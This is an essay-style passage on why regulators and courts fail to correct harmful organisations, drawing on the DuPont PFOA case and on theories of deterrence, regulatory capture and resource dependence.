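# How powerful organisations evade oversight when correction signals are weak

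## How an organisation is corrected, and what makes the signal weak

Regulators, auditors, courts and company boards exist partly to stop organisations from harming people. These *overseers* often succeed, but sometimes they fail for decades, even against well-known companies. Suppose a pigment plant discharges a solvent into a river that supplies drinking water to a town of 20,000 people some miles downstream. Cleaning the discharge would cost the owner $100 million. Over fifteen years, a few dozen more townspeople than usual develop kidney disease. What would have to happen for the plant to stop? Would the answer change if the owner were the largest employer in the county, or if it needed those same townspeople to staff the plant?

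### Five steps

A *correction signal* is information that an organisation is causing harm, reaching someone who could make it change. When a plant makes people ill, someone first has to notice that more people are ill than expected, and someone has to attribute the illness to the plant. An overseer then has to judge that the plant broke a rule or owes compensation, and impose a penalty. Finally, the plant has to change what it does, which a penalty does not guarantee. The signal can fail to have any effect at each of these steps.

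Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, split the early part of the sequence into naming (seeing an experience as an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, they wrote, and most of the loss comes early. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted. So a short list of lawsuits against a company is poor evidence that it does little harm.

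The later steps can fail too, and the chemical company DuPont is an unusually well-documented example. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines the case using thousands of internal documents that came out in litigation. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air, ground and drinking water around a plant in West Virginia. In the 1990s the Tennants, a nearby farming family, watched their cattle die after drinking from a creek close to a DuPont landfill. The harm was easy to notice, but local regulators attributed it to the family, telling them that they were not looking after their animals.

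Under a 1976 law, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already in use only if it had evidence of substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in company files. DuPont's first penalty, in 1997, was $200,000, on a product line where its managers had once estimated that profits of $100 million to $200 million a year were at stake. In 2005 the company paid the EPA $16.5 million for failing to disclose information. It kept using PFOA until 2013, then switched to another chemical in the same family, whose long-term health effects remain unsettled.

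DuPont itself had received the signal much earlier. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the area, and the samples contained PFOA. At a meeting that May, the company's business heads understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to carry on without installing equipment to cut the emissions, and production more than doubled. A correction signal is necessary but not sufficient, because the people who receive it must also want to act or be made to act by someone else.

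### Weak signals

A signal is *weak* when it is rare, late, noisy, hard to attribute or controlled by the organisation itself.

Disasters are a weak correction signal because they are rare. A reactor with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 97% chance of running for thirty years without one. A reactor ten times safer has a 99.7% chance, so an inspector can learn very little from thirty clean years about which of the two she is looking at.

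The correction signal reached DuPont late. The company's largest payment, a settlement of about $670 million, came in 2017, thirty-three years after the 1984 meeting. By the time news of PFOA began to surface, the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or the press did not mention them. The signal was also noisy. Shapira and Zingales estimate that each year of high exposure in a community of 70,000 people meant about one extra case of testicular cancer, which no family doctor would recognise as a pattern.

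Attribution is harder if four more plants on the imaginary river discharge the same solvent. The town may know exactly what is making people ill and still be unable to show whose solvent it was. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, give this problem as the main reason for having public investigators. Private lawsuits make use of victims' knowledge of who injured them, but in many breaches of environmental and safety rules the victims do not know, so someone else has to investigate.

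Control is the form that an organisation can do most about. DuPont reported PFOA to regulators under several different names. When its tests found the chemical above the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Other chemical companies also withheld information. When the EPA offered them a limited amnesty that year for risks they had failed to report, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Heyes (1994) calls the general practice of spending money to lower a firm's chance of detection "investing in uninspectability".

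The signal can be weak even when the organisation is not powerful. *Dominance* is an organisation's ability to shape what its overseers know, want or dare to do. A two-person dry-cleaning shop has almost none, yet its solvent can seep into the groundwater for thirty years before anybody tests a well. A dominant organisation can also escape correction when the signal is strong. In a town with one paper mill, dead fish may surface on the afternoon of a spill, just below the only outfall for fifty miles. Everybody knows the mill is responsible, but the council does nothing because the mill pays half the wages in town.

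The two ideas overlap, since shaping what overseers know is one way to weaken a signal. But a small firm that owns the only meter on its pipe also controls the signal, even if it has no power over anyone. DuPont had both power and control of the signal. It had helped shape the 1976 law, and the state regulator who signed the first consent agreement with the company later joined the consultancy DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. DuPont's history alone is not enough to tell which advantage did more of the damage.

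### The deterrence condition

An organisation that expects a penalty may behave well to avoid it, and most of the theory of enforcement concerns that expectation. In *Crime and Punishment*, the founding paper of the modern economic approach, Becker (1968) treated breaking the law as a choice like any other, in which people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. The analysis covers tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary, and economists have since applied it to firms.

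Take an organisation that cares only about how much money it makes on average. If it commits a violation it gains G. With probability p an overseer detects the violation, and the organisation then pays a penalty F. On average it comes out with G − pF, against zero if it complies. The penalty deters the violation when

p × F > G.

For the pigment plant, G is the $100 million it saves by leaving its discharge untreated. If overseers have an even chance of detecting the violation (p = 0.5), the penalty must exceed $200 million. If the signal is weak and p is 0.05, the penalty must exceed $2 billion, even though the plant discharges the same solvent and the same number of people get sick.

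The calculation assumes that detection leads to the right verdict, but overseers make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell explain why mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. Clearing the guilty lowers the expected cost of a violation, and penalising the innocent lowers the reward for complying, because a plant that cleans up may have to pay anyway. If overseers clear 20% of the guilty parties they investigate and penalise 10% of the innocent ones, the difference in expected penalty between violating and complying falls to 70% of what it would be without mistakes. At p = 0.5, the necessary penalty rises from $200 million to about $286 million.

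Delay reduces the present value of F. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use for 1984, a dollar due in thirty-three years was worth less than five cents, so DuPont's $670 million settlement in 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984.

In theory, a larger F can always make up for a smaller p. Becker saw why this would appeal to governments, since police and courts are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. If this is also true of companies (his evidence concerned crimes such as robbery and car theft), multiplying the fine by ten will not fully offset a tenfold fall in detection.

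### The penalty cap

A penalty's power to deter is also limited by what the party can pay, a problem Shavell (1986) examined in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 in either case. The *penalty cap* is the largest penalty that an organisation can pay, or that an overseer is able and willing to impose, whichever is smaller.

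Suppose the pigment company could pay at most $1 billion. At p = 0.5 that is ample. At p = 0.1 the expected penalty is exactly $100 million, the same as the gain, and below that no fine deters at all. Parliament may write a $5 billion penalty into the law and nothing changes. (An organisation that can push p or the cap down by its own influence crosses that line sooner.)

The cap also distorts decisions about accidents. A $10 million safety system that cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster by half a percentage point prevents $25 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a firm with only $1 billion to lose would save just $5 million in expected liability, so it would not buy it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He thought the problem extended to large firms, because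 a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even their holdings.

Lawmakers have ways round the cap, each with a drawback. They can require liability insurance, so that the firm's premium reflects the full expected harm. This works if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If it cannot, full cover removes the firm's remaining reason to take care. Lawmakers can also demand a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude parties who ought to be allowed in. Or they can regulate safety beforehand and rely less on penalties afterwards. In Shavell's 1983 paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation gives the right result by itself. Weak signals undermine both, because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, and the regulator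 knows too little about the risk.

### A real calculation, and what it omits

Shapira and Zingales apply the same condition to DuPont's 1984 decision. An incinerator for the PFOA waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, about $19 million in all at 1984 values. DuPont's legal sanctions up to 2017 came to roughly $1.1 billion, worth about $100 million in 1984. Leaving the waste untreated was therefore cheaper for DuPont as long as the chance of detection and punishment was below 19%. They put the harm to health in the surrounding communities at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate.

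They argue that the chance of DuPont being held liable was below 19%, because liability depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the farmers' case. Company email turned out to be searchable. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of some 65,000 people. If four events were independent and each had even odds, all four would occur only about 6% of the time.

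That reasoning probably goes too far. It covers only the odds of the route by which DuPont came to pay, and a company that escapes one lawyer or court may later face another. The 19% also leaves out damage to reputation. If DuPont had expected that damage to cost it a further $100 million, in 1984 money, the threshold would have fallen to 9.5%. Even so, a respected company with every means of cleaning up stood to profit from polluting if it put its chance of being caught and punished below about one in five, or below about one in ten if it also expected that loss of reputation.

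Nobody knows whether the executives reasoned like this. The documents contain no clear evidence that they consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo on the 1984 meeting omitted key details about PFOA and recorded a consensus that low exposure posed no health hazard. Managers who never make the calculation, or who make it with half the facts, will not respond to p and F as the condition predicts. Some will behave worse than it implies, while others will behave better because they would not poison a town for any amount of money. Becker's model accounts for this second group with a variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law.

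Honest error is a separate gap, because a company that does not know it is causing harm cannot weigh the violation against the penalty. A large penalty gives it a reason to find out only if ignorance is no excuse. Under the 1976 law ignorance was almost an excuse, since the duty to report began when a company believed it had evidence of substantial risk.

Money cannot undo some kinds of harm. PFOA, for example, does not break down in the environment, and it accumulates in human blood. A fine imposed after the chemical has reached the wells may deter other companies, but it does not remove it from the water. For such harm, the first two steps have to happen early, or the later steps hardly matter.

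There are three competing explanations for why correction fails. The first is that powerful organisations control their overseers, so even clear evidence of harm does not lead to correction. The second is that most organisations can be corrected because they depend on customers, workers, investors and regulators, and that correction fails when the people harmed have nothing the organisation needs. The third is that overseers fail mainly because they cannot see the harm or trace it to its source, and that they would fail in the same way against an organisation with no power.

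## The view that powerful organisations control their overseers

The first explanation is that powerful organisations influence the people whose job is to correct them. Officials, legislators and judges have to consider their careers, budgets and elections, and a large organisation can usually affect these more than the people it harms can. The best-known form of this influence is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

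### Small losses and large stakes

In the 1960s, the Chicago economist George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied American electricity regulation and found no evidence that it lowered prices. To explain why such regulation survived, Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries are usually regulated because they want to be, and that the rules mainly benefit them.

One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Hardly anybody would study oil policy to save $25, but the quota was worth as much as $2.5 billion in cash to the oil industry, which therefore had a strong reason to follow the policy closely.

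Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quota in an informed vote on it alone. But voters elect a representative who decides hundreds of questions. If she refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to replace her, while most of the people she has saved $25 will never find out. In return for favours, industries give political parties votes and resources, such as campaign money, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because everybody employs lawyers, so an industry can pay a congressman's law firm ordinary fees, whereas it would have to bribe a physician.

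Occasionally the industry's influence is easy to see. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Most of Stigler's examples concern industries that want rules, usually to keep competitors out. A polluter wants weak rules or no inspections. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), calls capture that weakens regulation "corrosive". The imbalance of stakes helps the polluter too. Forty extra cases of kidney disease among the 20,000 people downstream of the pigment plant would add a risk of one in 500 for each person over fifteen years. Few people would organise over a risk of that size even if they knew about it. The plant's owner has $100 million at stake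 and can act without recruiting anyone.

### What a regulator's silence is worth

Stigler wrote little about how an industry gets an agency to act in its favour. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), first circulated as a working paper in 1988.

Their model has a legislature, an agency and a firm that supplies something the public cannot do without. The legislature covers the firm's costs and pays it a fee, t, on top. Each unit of output costs β − e to make. Here β is the cost that comes with the firm's technology, and e is the amount by which the managers' effort brings it down. The managers would pay ψ(e) dollars to be spared that effort, and each further saving is harder than the last. The firm's surplus, or *rent*, is

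U = t − ψ(e),

and the firm will not produce if U is below zero.

The technology is either good, with a low β, or bad, with a β that is higher by Δ. The managers know which they have and the legislature does not. A legislature that knew would set t = ψ(e) and leave the firm no rent. Since it does not know, it has to offer terms that even a firm with bad technology would accept, so it pays ψ(e) for effort e. A firm with good technology can pose as a bad one, reach the same unit cost with only e − Δ of effort, and keep the difference:

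Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ).

Φ(e) is what secrecy is worth to the firm. Suppose ψ(e) = e²/2 in millions of dollars, Δ = 2, and the legislature asks a bad-technology firm for e = 6. The fee is then $18 million. A firm with good technology makes only 4 units of effort for the same fee, which costs it $8 million, so it keeps $10 million.

The agency's job is to find out which technology the firm has. Sometimes it obtains proof and sometimes it learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can put proof in a drawer and report that it found nothing. A firm with good technology would pay up to Φ(e) for that. Favours are a wasteful way to pay, because bribery carries legal risks and an official would rather have the cash than an expensive dinner. So a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste. Write s\* for the agency's ordinary income and s₁ for its income when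 it proves that the technology is good. The agency will disclose the proof only if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s\*) ≥ Φ(e).

If λ = 1, half of what the firm spends on favours goes to waste, and the agency needs a reward of at least $5 million for telling the truth.

The legislature can pay that reward, or it can make secrecy less valuable by asking the firm for less effort whenever the agency reports that it found nothing. At e = 4, Φ(e) falls to $6 million and the necessary reward falls to $3 million, but a firm that actually has bad technology produces at a higher cost. In the model, the legislature does best by combining the two.

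In this part of the model, the firm never bribes the agency, because the legislature has already offered the agency more than the firm would. The public still pays for the firm's potential influence, through rewards to the agency and weaker pressure on the firm to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole therefore describe attempts at collusion as probably only the tip of the iceberg. The larger part consists of rules that exist to prevent collusion.

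The model supports the capture view less than the paper's subtitle, *A Theory of Regulatory Capture*, suggests. With these numbers the firm's rent falls from $10 million to $6 million, so its power to influence the agency leaves the firm worse off. That result assumes that the legislature wants what is best for the public and takes no favours itself, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. If legislators behave as Stigler described, nobody offers the agency a reward for disclosure, and the firm keeps its secret in exchange for a few favours.

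The same reasoning applies to pollution. If an inspector's report would force the pigment plant to clean up, her silence is worth $100 million to the owner. With λ = 1, she and her agency would need to gain $50 million from publishing the report, and few inspectorates reward their staff on that scale.

The model also implies that a group has more power over an agency if it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency's only discretion is to hide information. In one version, a firm can install equipment to remove pollution, and only the firm knows what this costs. Its neighbours want as much pollution removed as possible, so they want the legislature to know the true cost. They gain nothing if the agency hides it, and organising themselves does not change the outcome. A polluter that wants the cost hidden therefore has an advantage over them, even if both sides have the same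 amount of money.

In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider public hearings, where advocacy groups can challenge a regulator who has sided with the industry. These groups are useful because they bring their own information or check the agency's.

### Influence without bribes

Outright bribes are uncommon, at least in the American agencies Laffont and Tirole had in mind. The substitutes they list include jobs in the industry after government service, friendships, donations to politicians who oversee the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. Dal Bó's research review, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), also covers coercive pressure, where an official gives in to avoid punishment rather than to earn a reward.

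The prospect of a future job may influence regulators more effectively than a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a firm has to pay bribes in secret, so a bribe does not show other regulators that the firm rewards leniency. Hiring a former regulator can show them this because it is public. Even if the state regulator who went to work for DuPont's consultancy never discussed a job while in office, his successors could infer from his hiring that leniency might be rewarded.

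Officials may also side with an industry because they believe what it tells them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in another essay from Lancieri and colleagues' collection, calls this "epistemic capture". The regulators' beliefs are incomplete or false, even though nobody has threatened them or promised them anything. An agency that gets most of its toxicology from chemical companies is clearly at risk of this.

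In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses can influence governments without contacting officials. Governments in market economies cannot order businesses to invest or hire, and can only make it attractive to do so. When a new rule lowers expected profits, businesses invest less, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Politicians learn to avoid such rules, even if no executive threatens them or thinks about politics. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg and its relations with the state's social democratic government.

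Organisations can easily exaggerate this power, because officials often cannot tell whether they would really lose the investment. A company can move a pigment plant but not a copper mine. The economist Anat Admati, also writing for Lancieri and colleagues, repeats a scene from a Washington memoir in which Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, tells a senator that bankers' warnings about new regulation are "all bullshit". Yet an official who suspects a bluff still has to decide whether to risk several thousand jobs, and she may lose her own job if she is wrong.

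Luigi Zingales described a feedback loop in "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017). The more market power a firm has, the more it can spend on politics and the more it stands to lose if the rules change. Its spending buys political power, which it uses to protect its market power. He named this the "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family. The loop implies that capture should get worse over time in concentrated industries, and that an overseer who waits for conclusive evidence may find the organisation harder to correct by the time she has it.

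Some organisations are too important to punish. In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He later said that people had misconstrued the remark, and that no bank was too big to jail. But the difficulty he described is real. The government gains by threatening a ruinous penalty before a violation, but carrying out the threat afterwards would not undo the damage and would hurt depositors, employees and suppliers who did nothing wrong. A bank that foresees this has no reason to believe the threat.

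An organisation's importance lowers the penalty cap in the deterrence condition. Suppose the pigment plant's owner could pay a $1 billion fine, but everyone knows that any fine above $300 million would close the plant and that the government will not let the county lose its largest employer. The effective cap is $300 million, so fines deter the owner only if the chance of detection is above one in three. The owner gets this protection without spending anything on influence.

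Laffont and Tirole's model contains a version of the same problem. If the legislature can do without firms that have bad technology, it can refuse to deal with them. A firm with good technology then gains nothing by pretending its technology is bad, so it has no reason to influence the agency. The legislature cannot refuse when the public needs the product whatever it costs.

Karl Deutsch, who studied governments as systems for handling information, described power more generally in *The Nerves of Government* (1963) as, in a sense, "the ability to afford not to learn". A powerful organisation can make its surroundings adjust to it, instead of having to adjust to them as a weak one does. DuPont, for example, could raise its own guideline for PFOA, whereas a small supplier would have had to clean up if its largest customer had set the limit.

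Deutsch's remark has a limit, because power lets an organisation ignore lessons only when somebody else would have to enforce them. An oil refinery that neglects its corroding pipes will have a fire regardless of its political influence, and it will lose equipment and perhaps staff. But if the pipes leak slowly into the groundwater under a neighbouring village, the refinery faces no consequences until someone imposes them.

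### When influence pays

Influence usually costs money, so an organisation will not always want it. In the pigment plant example, the owner gains G = $100 million from polluting, and the penalty is capped at $1 billion. If the detection probability is p = 0.15, the expected penalty is $150 million, so the owner installs the equipment. Now suppose that spending $10 million on lobbyists, friendly consultants and jobs for former inspectors would cut p to 0.08. The expected penalty would fall to $80 million, and the owner would pollute because doing so would leave a net gain of 100 − 80 − 10 = $10 million.

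If p had started at 0.5, the same proportional cut would have lowered it to about 0.27. The expected penalty would still have been about $267 million, so the owner would have complied rather than pay lobbyists.

More generally, let I be the cost of influence and k the fraction of the detection probability that remains afterwards (here 8/15). Polluting with influence beats complying when

G − k × p × F − I > 0,

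which with these numbers means a starting p below about 0.17. Below p = 0.1, where fines do not deter the owner anyway, the $10 million only reduces what it expects to pay.

| Starting p | Owner's best result without influence | Result of polluting with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $80 million (pollutes) | $79 million |
| 0.05 | $50 million (pollutes) | $63 million |
| 0.10 | $0 (indifferent) | $37 million |
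| 0.15 | $0 (complies) | $10 million |
| 0.50 | $0 (complies) | −$177 million |

Buying influence is therefore most profitable where signals are already weak, but not so weak that the owner has almost nothing to fear. In this example, the owner gains most from it at p = 0.1, where fines would just about have deterred the owner.

The table assumes that $10 million buys the same proportional cut everywhere, which probably understates the contrast. Detection is often unlikely because it depends on very few people, such as one inspector or the staff of the company's own laboratory. An owner can befriend a single inspector, but if fifty independent laboratories sample the river, befriending one of them hardly changes p. The arithmetic is the same if the owner uses influence to reduce the penalty instead.

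On these numbers, a regulator can tolerate a good deal of lobbying if its signal is strong, but very little if it is weak. It is therefore hard to say whether the lobbying or the weak signal is to blame when correction fails at p = 0.15. The owner would have complied without the influence, but the influence would not have been worth buying if the signal had been stronger.

### Objections and replies

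The most obvious problem with Stigler's thesis is that industries fight so many of the rules that supposedly serve them. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls the thesis "a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, and car companies strenuously opposed it. Carpenter adds that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to gain from the barriers those laws created for newcomers.

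Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s, accepts much of this. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he distinguishes the creation of a regulation from its operation. Industries often lose the fight over whether a rule will exist, but they still deal with the agency every week after public attention moves on. This claim is more modest than Stigler's, but it is the one that matters for correction, since most noticing, attributing and penalising happens after a law has passed.

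A second objection is that power attracts scrutiny. Reporters would rather expose a famous company than an obscure one, and lawyers prefer to sue defendants who can pay. Powerful lobbies also lose. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in road and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to drop the idea because most congressional districts had some truckers and a branch of their union, and it did. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, at a time when inflation was rising and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. Within about five years the committee's entire agenda was law, and the truckers' lobby had practically collapsed.

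Holders of the capture view can reply that the truckers lost once the cost reached the federal budget. Until then, millions of people had each been paying a little more for freight without noticing. The harm from a disease spread thinly over a river valley may never appear as a single expense in a budget. Scrutiny is also not the same as correction, since a famous company may face a higher p and a lower F. The objection seems right about conspicuous harms but much weaker about obscure ones, which reporters rarely hear of in time.

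Rival interests also lobby against each other. Susan Dudley, another contributor to Lancieri and colleagues, gives the example of American internet providers, which generally oppose being treated as public utilities. Amazon, Netflix and Facebook, which send content over the providers' networks, support that treatment for the providers but not for themselves. In Peltzman's version of the theory, a regulator seeks the outcome with the most support from all the groups involved, so no single industry gets everything it wants.

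This competition protects the public only when some rival wants what the public needs. A pigment maker that already treats its waste might well lobby for a rule that forces its competitors to do the same, and Sunstein notes that such rules can be good for society. But if every pigment maker discharges the solvent, nobody in the industry will ask for the rule. Opposing groups can even make matters worse. In Laffont and Tirole's main example, pollution rises with output, and the legislature orders less output when it is poorly informed. Both the firm and the environmentalists then gain from keeping the legislature uninformed, so their pressures reinforce each other.

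A harder objection to answer is that the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. It can attribute a regulator's leniency to capture by the industry, and its strictness to capture by the largest firms, which want to burden their smaller competitors. Stigler encouraged this kind of reasoning when he wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

Carpenter shows why that inference fails. A regulator has more data on old firms than on new ones, so even a perfectly neutral regulator will trust the old firms more. Her decisions will favour established companies even if none of them has influenced her. Stigler's own evidence has a similar weakness. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where the average railway haul was longer, and inferred that railways with long hauls had less reason to fear trucks and lobby against them. In a chapter on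 Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese relay Carpenter's alternative explanation that these states may just have had fewer people, so freight travelled further and heavy trucks endangered fewer people.

Regulators also make bad decisions for reasons unrelated to industry. The economist Andrei Shleifer points to ideology, ignorance and narrow missions, and describes a mistake that an interest group later protected. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43% while the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Cities had begun sending fire engines to medical emergencies. Shleifer thinks this saves few lives, if any, but firefighters' unions now defend it.

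In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Moss and Carpenter conclude that the older, more extreme diagnoses of capture no longer have compelling evidence, and that capture varies in degree and kind. Defenders of the view can accept this and still keep a version that makes predictions, provided they name the likely winner before looking at the result. They would predict that overseers catch a powerful organisation less often than a weak one for the same violation, or penalise it less when they do. If two plants spill the same solvent into the water supplies of similar rivals and the larger employer fares no better, the view has failed in that case.

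## The view that dependence keeps organisations correctable

The second explanation starts from *dependence*, an organisation's need for something that others control and could withhold. A town council may have no power over a paper mill that pays half the town's wages, but the mill's buyers can order from another mill, its bank can refuse the next loan, and its best engineers can move away. Nearly every organisation depends on many people at once, so on this view somebody can usually make it change.

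Customers and workers even have some advantages over official overseers. A customer can buy elsewhere without proof of wrongdoing, so a company can lose sales over a suspicion too weak to support a court case. Her threat to leave is also credible because leaving is in her interest, whereas a government that shuts a large bank damages its own economy.

### Power as the other side's need

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people or groups powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

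P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for what B would lose by switching. Emerson did not say exactly how these two factors combine, which he thought was a question for evidence. A company that dominates its regulator can still depend heavily on its bank, because power over the regulator gives it no power over the bank.

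The equation also holds in the other direction, and B's power over A does not cancel A's power over B. If a carmaker and its only gearbox supplier need each other equally, neither dominates, but each can still push the other into expensive changes.

Emerson expected unequal relations to be unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker side a reason to change the relation. In one of his examples, many home builders depend on a single loan agent for capital. The builders can reduce their demand for loans, perhaps by building fewer houses, or find other lenders. They can make the agent value their business more, for instance by giving him prestige, which is easy to give and widely prized. They can also form a coalition and borrow only as a group, so that he cannot play them off against each other. Emerson saw the rise of organised labour as a coalition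 of this kind.

People on the weaker side may also change their values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. This leaves the relation as unequal as before. The shipyard workers who took breathlessness for granted may have changed their values in this way. If so, their dependence on the shipyard helped to hide their injury from them.

Whichever side is weaker can make any of these moves. When customers have more power than the company, the company will look for ways to depend on them less.

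### How a company comes to need others less

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built on Emerson's idea to argue that outsiders can control an organisation because it depends on them for resources. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list three things that determine how much an organisation depends on a supplier: how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and how few alternatives there are. Every factory needs electricity, but an electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so the company has little power over the factory.

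A resource may be a tiny part of an organisation's spending and still be critical if the organisation cannot function without it (Nienhüser, 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). A discharge licence might cost the pigment plant only $5,000 a year, but the plant would have to close without it.

Pfeffer and Salancik illustrated the theory with Israeli managers and American defence contractors. In both cases, firms that depended more on the government complied more with its demands. This is good evidence that dependence gives power to someone who already knows what to ask for, but weaker evidence that it helps correct harms nobody has noticed.

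The theory also describes ways a company can reduce its dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) ranks them by how much each constrains the company. The least constraining is to keep a second supplier. A company can also grow, join a trade association, form an alliance, or offer a board seat to someone it depends on. Reserves help too, since a plant with six months of raw materials can keep running through a supplier's boycott.

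Merger is the most constraining option. A company can buy its supplier or its customer, which brings the resource inside. It can buy competitors, which leaves its customers with fewer alternatives. Or it can diversify into other industries, so no single customer matters much.

Political action can also remove a dependence. Davis and Cobb describe a large Michigan property company that faced an unwelcome out-of-state takeover bid. It persuaded the Michigan legislature to pass a law blocking the bid, supposedly to save local jobs, which included those of its own managers. The managers had depended on shareholders who could sell to someone else, and the law took that choice away.

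These escapes do not always work. Companies that diversified in the 1960s and 1970s became likely takeover targets in the 1980s, when buyers acquired nearly a third of the Fortune 500. Their managers had reduced their dependence on particular customers but not on investors. Davis and Cobb also report that Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) found mergers are more common between firms that need each other and less common where one firm has most of the power, because the stronger firm does not want to give up its advantage. A company dominated by one large customer therefore may not be able to escape through a merger, which gives some support to the dependence view.

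Concealment is a more serious problem for the view. An organisation facing an outside demand can comply, but Nienhüser notes that compliance invites further demands. It can instead create the illusion that it has already met the demand, or suppress information that would show it hasn't. A company that would lose its customers if they learned of a harm has a strong reason to hide it. So while dependence can make a company behave better, it can also weaken the correction signal.

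### One company with three dependences

Suppose the pigment company sells most of its output to one carmaker, relies on thirty engineers with scarce skills, and needs a discharge licence that the state renews every five years. There are no fines in this example, and leaving the solvent untreated still saves the company $100 million.

The owner estimates that if the plant pollutes, there is a 20% chance of losing the carmaker, which would cost the company $250 million. There is also a 20% chance of losing the engineers, who live in the town downstream, which would cost $150 million, and a 10% chance of losing the licence, which would cost $600 million. If these losses simply add up, polluting has an expected cost of 50 + 30 + 60 = $140 million, so the owner treats the waste.

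| What the company still depends on | Expected loss from polluting | Owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker, engineers and licence | $140 million | Treat the waste |
| Carmaker and licence | $110 million | Treat the waste |
| Licence only | $60 million | Pollute, and gain $40 million |
| None of them | $0 | Pollute, and gain $100 million |

The owner first trains sixty more engineers, so that no group of thirty is indispensable, and nothing happens to the river. Then the company merges with a rival that supplies a dozen other carmakers, and the plant stops treating its waste. Finally the legislature, worried about jobs, makes the licence permanent, and the owner keeps the whole $100 million.

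Several changes can weaken correction without any visible effect before one more ends it, so the lack of change in the river after the first step does not show that the engineers had never mattered. Which change starts the pollution depends on the order in which they happen. If the merger had come first, the expected loss would have fallen to $90 million and the plant would have begun polluting at once, with the engineers and the licence still in place.

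The example favours the dependence view in one respect, because all three parties want the plant to stop polluting. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) emphasises that an organisation faces competing demands from many outside bodies. If the carmaker cares mostly about cheap pigment, the company's dependence on the carmaker is a reason to leave the waste untreated, and the merger might help the river.

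### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what brings a declining organisation back to good performance. Its customers or members can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. Exit costs the organisation money, but managers who see sales fall by 4% may not know whether the cause is price, quality or something else. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a 1980 commentary on Hirschman, describes exit as an ambiguous signal and voice as one rich in information.

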